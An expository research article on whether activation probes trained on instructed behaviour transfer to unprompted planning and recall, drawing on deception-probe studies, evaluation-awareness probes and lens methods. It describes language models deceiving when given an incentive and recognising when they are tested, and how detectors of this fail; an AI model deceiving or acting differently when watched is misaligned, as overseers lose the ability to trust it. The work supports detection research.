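# Do activation probes trained on prompted behaviour work on unprompted planning and recall in language models?

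## Probes, prompted behaviour and unprompted processes

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a concept or behaviour from the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. Researchers build probes to catch things the output may not show, such as that an answer is a lie, or that the model has already chosen the last word of a line it has barely begun. Probes learn from labelled examples, and the easiest way to get these is to instruct the model, for example to lie in one conversation and be honest in another, or to think of a particular word. But people who use probes mostly want to know what the model does without such instructions.

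It is an open question whether probes trained on instructed planning or recall work on the unprompted kind, because no known study has tested this. Planning here means representing a later part of the output before writing it, and choosing earlier words to fit it. Recall means bringing up a stored fact or an unstated intermediate entity that the answer depends on. The evidence has to come from related experiments, mainly on deception, where researchers have labelled both instructed and unprompted cases.

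### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token itself) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe can detect at one depth what the model computed in an earlier layer.

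An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 32 layers that reads a 200-token prompt produces 6,400 of them, and the investigator has to choose which to examine. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Most of the information that interests investigators is in the layers between these two.

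*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) shows that a probe's accuracy depends on the token and layer it is applied to. Ashok and May trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to predict which answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question after writing an explanation. At layer 18 of 32, on the final token of the input, the probes beat chance on all eight datasets before the model had written anything. When they probed tokens in the first quarter of the question instead, the predictions were close to random. Probes on early layers also did badly, and the best results came from middle or late layers, depending on the dataset.

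### Two linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. A linear probe scores an activation by projecting it onto one learned direction. Most work on language models finds that direction in one of two ways.

One is logistic regression. Write h for the activation, w for a vector of weights of the same length and b for a single number, the offset. The probe's estimate that the concept is present is

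p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training picks the w and b that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, treat logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline that other methods have to beat.

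The other is the difference-of-means direction, which needs no fitting at all:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it), and score(h) = v·h

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. If the examples with the concept average (4, 1) and those without it average (1, 2), then v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). A new activation (4, 2) scores 3×4 − 1×2 = 10. The point halfway between the two means scores 6, so a probe with its threshold there classifies the new activation as having the concept. When there are many concepts instead of two classes, the investigator can subtract the mean over all concepts from each concept's mean. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced the two-class method as mass-mean probing and found that it identified directions for true and false statements better than other linear probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*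 (2025) contrasts probes that rely on an assumption about geometry with probes that only maximise the probability of the labels.

With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred training examples, logistic regression can nearly always find a combination of dimensions that separates the examples, whether or not that combination is useful. A difference of means is less prone to overfitting, but it includes every average difference between the two groups. If all the lying prompts contain the word "deceive" and none of the honest ones do, either probe may learn to detect that word.

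A good score also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives an example using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a readout that ranks vocabulary words by how strongly an activation disposes the model, on average, to say them. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" ranked high whatever the task. When the model was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, and the model went on in fluent Spanish. Only a causal test of this kind, which changes an internal representation and checks whether the output changes as predicted, can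 show whether the model is using the information it represents.

### Scoring a probe

Two measures recur in this literature, and they can disagree about the same probe. Take five answers, two of them lies:

| Answer | What the model did | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | lied | 0.9 |
| B | was honest | 0.6 |
| C | lied | 0.4 |
| D | was honest | 0.3 |
| E | was honest | 0.1 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, two lies (A and C) and three honest answers (B, D and E) make six pairs. A scores above all three honest answers, and C scores above D and E but not B. The lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

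Balanced accuracy needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags A and B. It catches one of the two lies (0.50) and leaves two of the three honest answers unflagged (0.67), so its balanced accuracy is the average of those rates, 0.58. Its plain accuracy is three out of five, the same as that of a useless probe that labels every answer honest. The useless probe's balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level.

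The difference matters when researchers apply a probe in a new setting. If every score in the table were half as large there, the ordering would not change, so AUROC would stay at 0.83. But every answer would fall below the threshold, and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5. The probe would need a new threshold but could keep its direction, which balanced accuracy alone would not reveal.

### What counts as unprompted

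Prompted (or instructed) behaviour is behaviour or thought that the prompt explicitly asks for. An unprompted (or spontaneous) process is internal work that the model does for a task without the prompt asking for it or naming it. Three pairs illustrate the difference.

Lying is the most researched case. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios containing a fact and then a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt instructed the model to answer honestly or deceptively. In the spontaneous version, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but left the choice open.

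A second pair of examples concerns a word held in mind. In the prompted case, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had Claude models write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and found the word represented in their activations. In the unprompted case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the line "The soldier marched into the night" and has to complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, before the model has written any of it, the J-lens already shows "fight", the word that will end the line.

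The last pair of examples involves recall. In the first, the model is asked to think of an animal and then name it. In the second, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens detects it in the middle layers.

An internal process is unprompted if the prompt does not request it, even if the prompt requests the output that the process helps produce. For example, a request to complete a couplet includes the rhyme but not the planning behind it. The model is not told to pick the rhyme word first, and it could in principle write the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. If the prompt included the sentence "choose your rhyme word before you begin", the same planning would be prompted.

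Some cases fall between prompted and unprompted behaviour. Lindsey also tried prompts that promised the model a reward for thinking about a word instead of ordering it to do so, with similar results. In the J-lens study, merely mentioning a concept could prime it almost as strongly as instructing the model to focus on it, so a prompt that names the target word is a poor test of spontaneous thought even if it contains no command. Tillman and Mossing use "prompted probing" in a different sense, for a technique in which the monitor appends a question, such as whether a passage contains violence, and probes the activations that follow. The prompt is part of the measurement, so the term applies whether or not the behaviour in the passage was instructed.

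### Why the training data are prompted

The main advantage of prompted behaviour is that nobody has to judge the answers to label them. Luikham labelled the instructed answers by looking up which instruction the prompt contained. The spontaneous answers needed a second language model as judge. In a hand check of 120 responses, the judge and the human agreed 85 per cent of the time on fabrication and 82 per cent on omission.

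Natural cases can also be scarce. Luikham's judge scored answers for fabrication from 0 to 100, and the baseline score was 92.8 when the model was instructed to deceive but only 6.2 when it was just given an incentive. A planned study of distortion, a subtler form of deception, could not go ahead because the model produced so few spontaneous examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write that people monitoring for rare misbehaviour generally have thousands of harmless examples but only a handful of harmful ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to evaluate detectors of strategic deception, which is the deliberate attempt to create a false belief in order to bring about some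 outcome.

The scarcity argument is weaker for planning and recall, because any couplet or two-step question supplies a case. The finished text also supplies a rough label, just as Ashok and May could read their labels off the model's output without annotating by hand. But the rhyme word at the end of a line is only a proxy label, an observable stand-in for a hidden internal state. The model may have written that word without representing it six tokens earlier. If the model is instructed to think of the word, the label records the instruction, not whether the model thought of it. In the J-lens experiments, the requested concept surfaced on a substantial fraction of trials, though some way short of all of them.

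### What a drop in score can mean

Transfer is how well a probe trained in one setting scores in another. Because some settings are harder to probe than others, a transfer score should be compared with the within-setting ceiling, the score of a probe trained and tested in the target setting. If a probe trained on prompted behaviour scores below that ceiling, there are three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

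A model may represent a concept differently when no prompt asks for it. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector generalises only if some consistent internal mechanism operates in both settings, and they expect the simpler kinds of deception to run on separate, special-purpose mechanisms. Line length is an example outside deception. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks them at about the right column, so it must be tracking the character count, yet number words are essentially absent from the J-lens. They appear when the model is asked how long the lines are. Similarly, the model correctly continues a story in the past tense, but "past" appears in the J-lens only when the question is about tense. A probe trained on prompted representations could therefore miss information that the model has and uses.

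The concept may instead be absent, in which case a low reading is correct. A model that answers "8" because it has memorised a common sentence about spiders may do so without ever representing "spider". The concept can also be absent from the examples used to train the probe. Smith and colleagues discuss a test scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if it were writing fiction, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. If the model is writing a scene and doesn't intend to deceive anyone, a probe trained on such answers has learned to detect role-play, and there is no reason to expect it to respond to a real lie.

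The label may also be wrong. Many datasets label an answer as a lie when it contradicts what the model states elsewhere, which assumes that the model's beliefs stay the same across prompts. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to talk the model out of the claim. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest answer labelled as a lie, and a probe that correctly classifies it as honest is scored as wrong.

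A probe trained in the target setting provides a ceiling that helps to tell these explanations apart. If it does well and the prompted probe does badly, the information is present, and the most likely explanation is that the model represents it differently in the two settings, provided that the better probe is not relying on a surface cue in the text. If both do badly, it is more likely that the information is absent or the labels are wrong, although the information might also be present in a form that no linear probe can read. A causal test can then show whether the supposed concept affects the output at all.

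To test probes on planning and recall, an investigator has to start with the prompted training set, because its contrasts determine what a probe can learn. The investigator then chooses a linear probe, a lens or a learned decoder (a trained model that answers questions about activations or describes them in words) to read the activations. The first test of transfer is on deception, where both prompted and unprompted examples have labels. Planning and recall come next, with proxy labels and causal tests in place of direct labels. Where proxies are too weak, researchers can create ground truth by training a known hidden state into a model. The last step before deciding how far to trust the probe is to correct its scores for wrong labels and shortcuts.

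## Building the training set from prompted behaviour

A probe for planning can target the act of planning or the content of the plan, such as the word "fight". Investigators usually get a direction for a behaviour by contrasting two instructions. For a word, they ask the model to talk about it, or to think about it while writing something else. With each method, the resulting direction partly reflects the prompts used.

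### Contrasting instructions

Deception probes are the best-developed example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) took statements of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and inserted each one as the model's reply in two conversations. The system prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one conversation, and a deceptive person doing so in the other. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations from the reply to predict which system prompt preceded it. They left out the last five tokens, so the training data might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

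The reply is identical in both conversations, so the probe can only learn from how the system prompt changes the activations on later tokens. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this difference as the intent to deceive. But the model did not choose the reply, and a trace of the word "deceptive" in the activations would separate the two classes just as well.

An investigator could build a planning probe the same way, by contrasting "choose your rhyme word before you begin" with an instruction to write one word at a time. The resulting direction might represent planning or having been told to plan. Only the planning would be present when the model completes a couplet without that instruction.

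### "Tell me about X"

To get a direction for a concept, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the activation on the last token before its reply. He did this for 50 words and subtracted from each activation the average activation over other words. The subtraction removes what these requests share, including their format, but not what is specific to one word, which includes the fact that the word has just appeared and that the model is about to talk about it.

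If a planning probe also picks up the model's readiness to talk about a word, that may do little harm, since a planned rhyme is a word the model will soon write. It is a bigger problem for recall. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the model never says "spider", so a direction that mostly represents an upcoming discussion of spiders could miss the recall.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits each concept vector, built by the same recipe, into a combination of up to 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped one item's representation for another's. Swapping along the J-lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared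 with 5 per cent for swapping along the remainder, rescaled to the same size. So most of a "Tell me about X" vector has little to do with what the model can report, and a probe that projects onto the whole vector may largely measure something else.

The recipe also works less well on some models. On Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, vectors built this way barely distinguished unrelated text from text that was about a concept but didn't name it. Vectors taken from the tokens of the concept's name in four short sentences did better. This suggests that any concept direction can be checked easily by scoring it on passages that imply the concept but never name it.

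### "Think about X" while copying a sentence

The third method comes closest to a silent plan or an unstated fact, because the word is not supposed to appear in the output. In the "aquariums" experiment, Lindsey also gave the Claude models a control prompt that told them not to think about the word. He measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the copied sentence and the word's "Tell me about X" vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. He used the similarities with vectors for unrelated words as a baseline.

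Every Claude model Lindsey tested represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. The representation was weaker when the models were told not to, but in most of them it was still above baseline. The difference between the two conditions generally emerged in the second half of the layers and was concentrated on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. In Claude Opus 4.1 the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, where it could no longer affect the next word, but in the older Claude 3 models it persisted to the end. Lindsey warns that he used only one or a few prompt templates per experiment and that results probably depend on the choice of template.

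Replications found the same effect in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with size. Since even the small models show the effect, the mechanism is probably simple. Lindsey suggests one possible mechanism based on attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some attention may carry the word forward whatever the instruction, and "think about" may strengthen the copying by marking the word as worth attending to. If so, the activations contain a word retrieved from the prompt, whereas a rhyme the model chose itself must come from somewhere else.

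A separate replication on Gemma 3 27B gives another reason for caution. The model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 "think" trials, mostly because it inserted the word, compared with only 4 of 2,500 "don't think" trials. Even with the failures excluded, the word was most strongly represented on tokens such as "the" and "of", where it could plausibly have come next. So part of what the method elicits looks like a tendency to output the word.

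### What a bare mention does

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the J-lens to the copying task. In one example, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the lens across a range of layers. Without such an instruction, the target almost never appeared in the lens, so its appearance was not due to the copied sentence.

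That near-zero baseline doesn't show that the instruction was responsible, because removing the instruction also removes the word. The experimenters therefore tried other kinds of prompt, with five to eight phrasings of each. The pattern below held when the target was a member of a category or the answer to a sum.

| Prompt | Typical wording | How often the target topped the J-lens |
|---|---|---|
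| No instruction | (copy the sentence) | almost never |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | above zero, but well below a mention |
| Mention | X appears, with no instruction attached | on most trials |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | about as often as a mention |
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | slightly more often than a mention |

The scoring was generous. A trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any token, so a brief echo of the prompt would be enough. Results differed on a third task, in which the model had to keep track of line width. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width varied from 14 to 56 per cent, depending on the wording of the instruction.

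Lindsey's control prompts, such as "I often think about {word}" and "I don't often think about {word}", produced little or no difference between the affirmative and negative versions. This is compatible with priming, since a mention could raise the word's representation equally in both versions. The Gemma 3 27B replication is harder to reconcile with strong priming, because its "don't think" prompts scored barely above prompts that never named the word. But the replication averaged over all tokens instead of taking the best one, and it used a different model, so either difference could explain the result. How strongly a mention primes a concept outside the Claude models is still uncertain.

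A simple model shows how priming affects a probe. Suppose that while the language model copies a sentence, its activation is the sum of the sentence's contribution and up to three other parts: m, a trace of X's appearance in the prompt; i, a trace of the instruction to hold something in mind; and c, the thought of X. Suppose also that merely mentioning X produces a fraction a of c. The difference-of-means direction then depends on what the investigator subtracts from the "think about X" examples.

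| Negative examples | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| Prompts that never name X | m + i + c |
| Prompts that only mention X | i + (1 − a)c |
| Prompts that say to think about Y, where every prompt in the set names both X and Y | (1 − a)(c for X − c for Y) |

Ordinary negatives leave the thought, the trace of the word and the trace of the instruction in the direction. Mention-only negatives remove the trace of the word, but if a is close to 1 they also remove most of the thought, leaving mainly the trace of the instruction. Naming two words in every prompt and varying which one the model should think about cancels both traces. The remaining signal is weaker but points in the right direction. Real activations may not be additive, and the trace of an instruction may depend on the word.

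In unprompted cases such as the "fight" and "spider" examples, both m and i are zero. A probe that relies on either trace will score these cases too low. It will also give false positives when a prompt names the word but the model does not use it.

An instruction can also make a concept's name prominent without changing the representation that the concept would normally produce. In another J-lens experiment, the prompt asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python. Three similar tests covered verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations. A separate probe, trained on real examples of each property, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, but moved by three to six standard deviations on text that really had the property.

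The test shows that "imagine this is Python" is a poor substitute for Python code as a training example. It does not show how an ordinary probe would have scored, because the experimenters had removed the J-lens directions from the probe. If planning works the same way, an instruction to imagine or pretend to plan could make the activations represent the word "planning" without the model doing the computation that planning involves.

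### Thirty-six ways to say the same thing

After settling on a method, an investigator still has to choose the wording of the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual probe is a difference-of-means direction between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Two earlier studies that used such probes reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

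Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs. Both framings in a pair surrounded byte-identical task text. For every model, he computed a direction from each pair and scored it on 400 separate items labelled as testing or deployment in an existing dataset. The score was the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect.

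The table shows the scores for three pairs of framings on four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The pairs differ only in the deployment framing. They share an evaluation framing that describes a trial under human oversight. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
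| An agent partway through a job for a user | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind a production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation between awareness and size and 15 gave a negative one. The results of both earlier studies lie within the range of these correlations. An investigator would conclude that awareness grows with size if they happened to write about an agent, but that it shrinks if they wrote about a private chat.

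Because a correlation over four models could easily be noise, Noël repeatedly split the scoring items in half and computed each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correction for the smaller samples, so the slope is largely a stable property of the wording. He also repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, and found correlations of both signs in each family. On OLMo-2, however, 83 per cent of the pairs gave a positive correlation, so most investigators would have reached the same answer there.

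The directions also depended on the wording. Noël compared directions across all ten of his main models, which came from four families. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, while 39.9 per cent was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5 per cent to the deployment framing.

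A single task text recovered a pair's direction almost perfectly, at a similarity of 0.9925. Adding hundreds of examples under one framing therefore measures that framing more precisely. The similarity was this high partly because only the framing varies in this design. On the training set from one of the earlier studies, where the items differ in form, one item recovered the direction at a similarity of only 0.138.

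### How many framings are enough

Noël then divided up the variance in the scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent. A much larger part came from interactions, meaning that a framing that raised one model's score might lower another's. He summarised the consequences with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the scores would rank the models if someone repeated the study with other framings and items:

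reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

Here M is the variance between models, F is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, I is the corresponding variance for items, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses k pairs of framings and n blocks of items.

The paper's ratios and limiting values imply the size of each component. With M set to 1, F is about 46, I about 3.4 and R about 33. For one pair of framings and the four blocks of items in the study, the coefficient is

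1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) = 1 / 56.1 ≈ 0.018

With one pair and unlimited items, the last two terms vanish but the 46 remains, so the coefficient rises only to 1/47, or 0.021. Ten pairs and four blocks give 1 / (1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.83), or about 0.14. With four blocks and unlimited pairs, the coefficient levels off at 0.54 because the error from items remains.

This formula assumes the pairs are independent, but the 36 pairs reuse the same six framings on each side. After correcting for this reuse, Noël reports 0.257 for the full set. The conventional standard is 0.80, and the Qwen2.5 models could not reach it with any number of framings. He estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if the models really differed as much as their published scores suggest. On OLMo-2, where the measured differences between models are larger, the formula gives ten pairs.

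These coefficients apply to comparisons between models, so a reliability of 0.018 doesn't mean that a probe from a single framing is useless for detecting when one particular model is planning. The similarity of 0.3749 is more worrying for that purpose, because it means that two reasonable wordings of the same request would produce substantially different probes.

### A direction without content

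Noël also asked how well a direction would score if it carried no information about evaluation. One of the earlier studies had released its training set, which consists of 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. The original direction is the average difference between the versions. Noël kept the questions, models and layers but in effect tossed a coin for each question to decide which version to subtract from which:

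d = average over questions of s × (a − b), where s is +1 or −1 at random

The random signs remove any consistent meaning from the average. Yet across four models and two prompt formats, these content-free directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. The published score exceeded the content-free one by two standard deviations in only three of the eight combinations of model and format.

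The scoring items explain much of this. The testing examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment examples are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for the testing examples and "write" for the user requests. Any direction that responds to the format will separate such items, and taking the best layer raises the score further. Noël concludes that these scores are weak evidence that the models represent being tested, but does not rule out such a representation.

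He found a similar pattern when he added refusal as a second concept. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept beat their content-free control by two standard deviations. A test set for planning and recall would have an equivalent problem if the positives were all couplets and the negatives all prose, since a direction that detects verse would appear to detect planning.

The study's main variance figures come from four models of one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. They do not carry over exactly to OLMo-2, which goes up to 32 billion. There, the model accounted for 13.1 per cent of the variance, and the reliability for one pair was 0.263. Noël designed his framings to vary, so they are not a sample of what researchers would write, although the earlier results fall within their range. Refusal appears only in the content-free test, so the figures on wording rest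 on one main concept.

### The same problem in deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues found that wording was also the main influence on deception probes, in a larger model and with a different kind of classifier. They trained 2,000 logistic regression probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, then repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

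| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The percentages depend partly on how widely each choice varied. On Gemma, for example, the probes covered only three layers (20, 25 and 31), and a wider range would probably have made the layer matter more. But the results for the two models agree closely, so the effect of the prompts is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

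The prompts that worked best also differed from one kind of deception to another. The default pair of honest and deceptive prompts averaged 0.689 across ten test datasets, and the best single replacement pair averaged 0.721. Picking the best prompts for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit on what better wording could achieve. This suggests that a planning probe might also need prompts suited to the kind of planning it has to detect. For example, a probe trained on prompts about choosing rhymes may be poor at detecting when a model plans the steps of a proof.

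### Choosing the prompts

To train a probe for planning or recall, the investigator should first hold the task text fixed. If the model copies the same sentences in the positive and negative examples, the probe can't learn to tell one kind of text from another. The investigator should then write several framings for each side and pair each positive framing with each negative one. Six on each side give 36 pairs, as in Noël's design. If only the positive framings varied, the direction would still depend on the wording of the negatives, and the table of deployment framings shows how much that can matter.

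Some negatives should mention the target word without an instruction to think about it. If a probe scores these as high as the positives, it might be detecting the mention, or the mention might have primed the thought. These negatives are therefore more useful as a separate test than as the only negatives. To avoid the ambiguity, every prompt could name both "fight" and "silence" and instruct the model to think about one of them. Another option is to use negatives that describe the word as irrelevant, because this wording suppressed the concept in Claude models far better than forbidding the thought.

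The last safeguard is to report the score for every pair of framings, along with the score of a content-free direction computed in the same way. An average could hide that the probe works under one wording and fails under another. Small technical decisions belong in the report too, because they can change the results. Noël tried 12 implementations that all fitted the same published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in scores, more than any other factor. At one point, a change in how a file encoded its line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

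## Choosing what to read the activations with

A supervised probe depends on the investigator's examples, and changing their wording can change the probe. It also detects only what it was trained to detect. A probe for "fight" gives no reading for "light", and a probe for the act of planning does not identify the planned word. The two main alternatives, lenses and learned decoders, don't require an investigator to write contrasting prompts for each concept. A lens translates an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary, while a learned decoder can describe it in whole sentences. Both have their own biases, mostly from how they were made.

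### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns the final activation into a score for every token, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. If h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, then

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token and produces a score for each token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the vector.

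The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a concept has the same direction at layer ℓ as at the output. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix takes the score for "spider" from the first number and the score for "web" from the second. If the activation at layer ℓ is (1, 3), the logit lens ranks "web" first. But if later layers swap the two numbers, the final activation is (3, 1), and the model gives "spider" the higher score.

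The assumption is reasonable in late layers but gets worse in earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* still rates the logit lens as useful in practice, though less reliable than the J-lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens favoured certain tokens regardless of content and failed entirely on some models, including the open models BLOOM and OPT.

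The tuned lens tries to correct the change in coordinates by learning a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ starts as the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged, and the vector b_ℓ starts at zero. Training then adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes the measure of closeness as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

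This objective is a poor fit for recall. On the question about the animal that spins webs, the final prediction is "8", so training rewards the tuned lens for showing "8" as early as it can. If an intermediate activation represents "spider", the lens can learn that such activations usually precede "8" and show "8" instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this tendency to "skip ahead" on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, and rates the tuned lens as less useful than the logit lens or the J-lens for inspecting internal computation.

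### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also applies a matrix to the activation before the unembedding, but its matrix comes from measuring how changes to that activation affect the model's final activations. A tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position t and at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, the effect is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes the relationship. Each entry is the change in one number in the final activation per unit of change in one number in the activation at layer ℓ.

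The Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next, so the J-lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The study of Claude models averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. In the two-dimensional example, J_ℓ would swap the two numbers, so the J-lens would correctly rank "spider" first.

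Averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 on all 1,000 prompts, and raises the score of "eight" by 5 but only on ten prompts that ask about legs. The average gain is 0.2 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight", so the J-lens associates the direction with "spider". Including later positions matters for planning, because a word can then rank high even if the model won't say it for several tokens. For this reason, *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the J-lens as a prediction of the next token.

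A community article, *J-Space* (2026), compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24, whereas "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. This is one prompt, but it fits the finding in the Claude models that the lenses agree in the last several layers and differ in earlier ones.

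### Why a lens needs no prompted examples

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token. Projecting an activation onto the row for "fight" gives a score, as a linear probe does, but the weights come from the model's own layers and unembedding matrix, averaged over generic text. Computing this direction doesn't require instructing the model to think of fighting, so it avoids the traces of the instruction and of the mentioned word that contaminate a difference-of-means direction. The activation projected onto it can still contain those traces.

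Some evidence suggests that the J-lens directions are the right ones for reading what a model can report. In the experiment that swapped one item in a category for another, swapping along these directions succeeded in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent for the J-lens part of a "Tell me about X" vector. But the task was prompted and ended in a verbal report, which favours a readout built from effects on what the model says.

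*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares transformers with a Bayes filter, a procedure that infers hidden states from a sequence of observations. It finds that the J-lens recovers directions associated with the hidden states without using labels. The lens gives less weight to states whose effects are less consistent across contexts. This helps it find general concepts, but could make it miss a state that matters only in a particular kind of task.

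### What a lens can miss

All three lenses can name only single tokens. "Spider" may be one token, but many names and phrases are not, and a plan such as "end on a question" has no natural one-word label. *Silent Dissent* (2026) handles multi-word names by looking up the first token of each content word and taking the best rank. This may produce false matches, because many other words can start with the same token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction from the full text of each candidate phrase and ranks the candidates by how well they match the activation.

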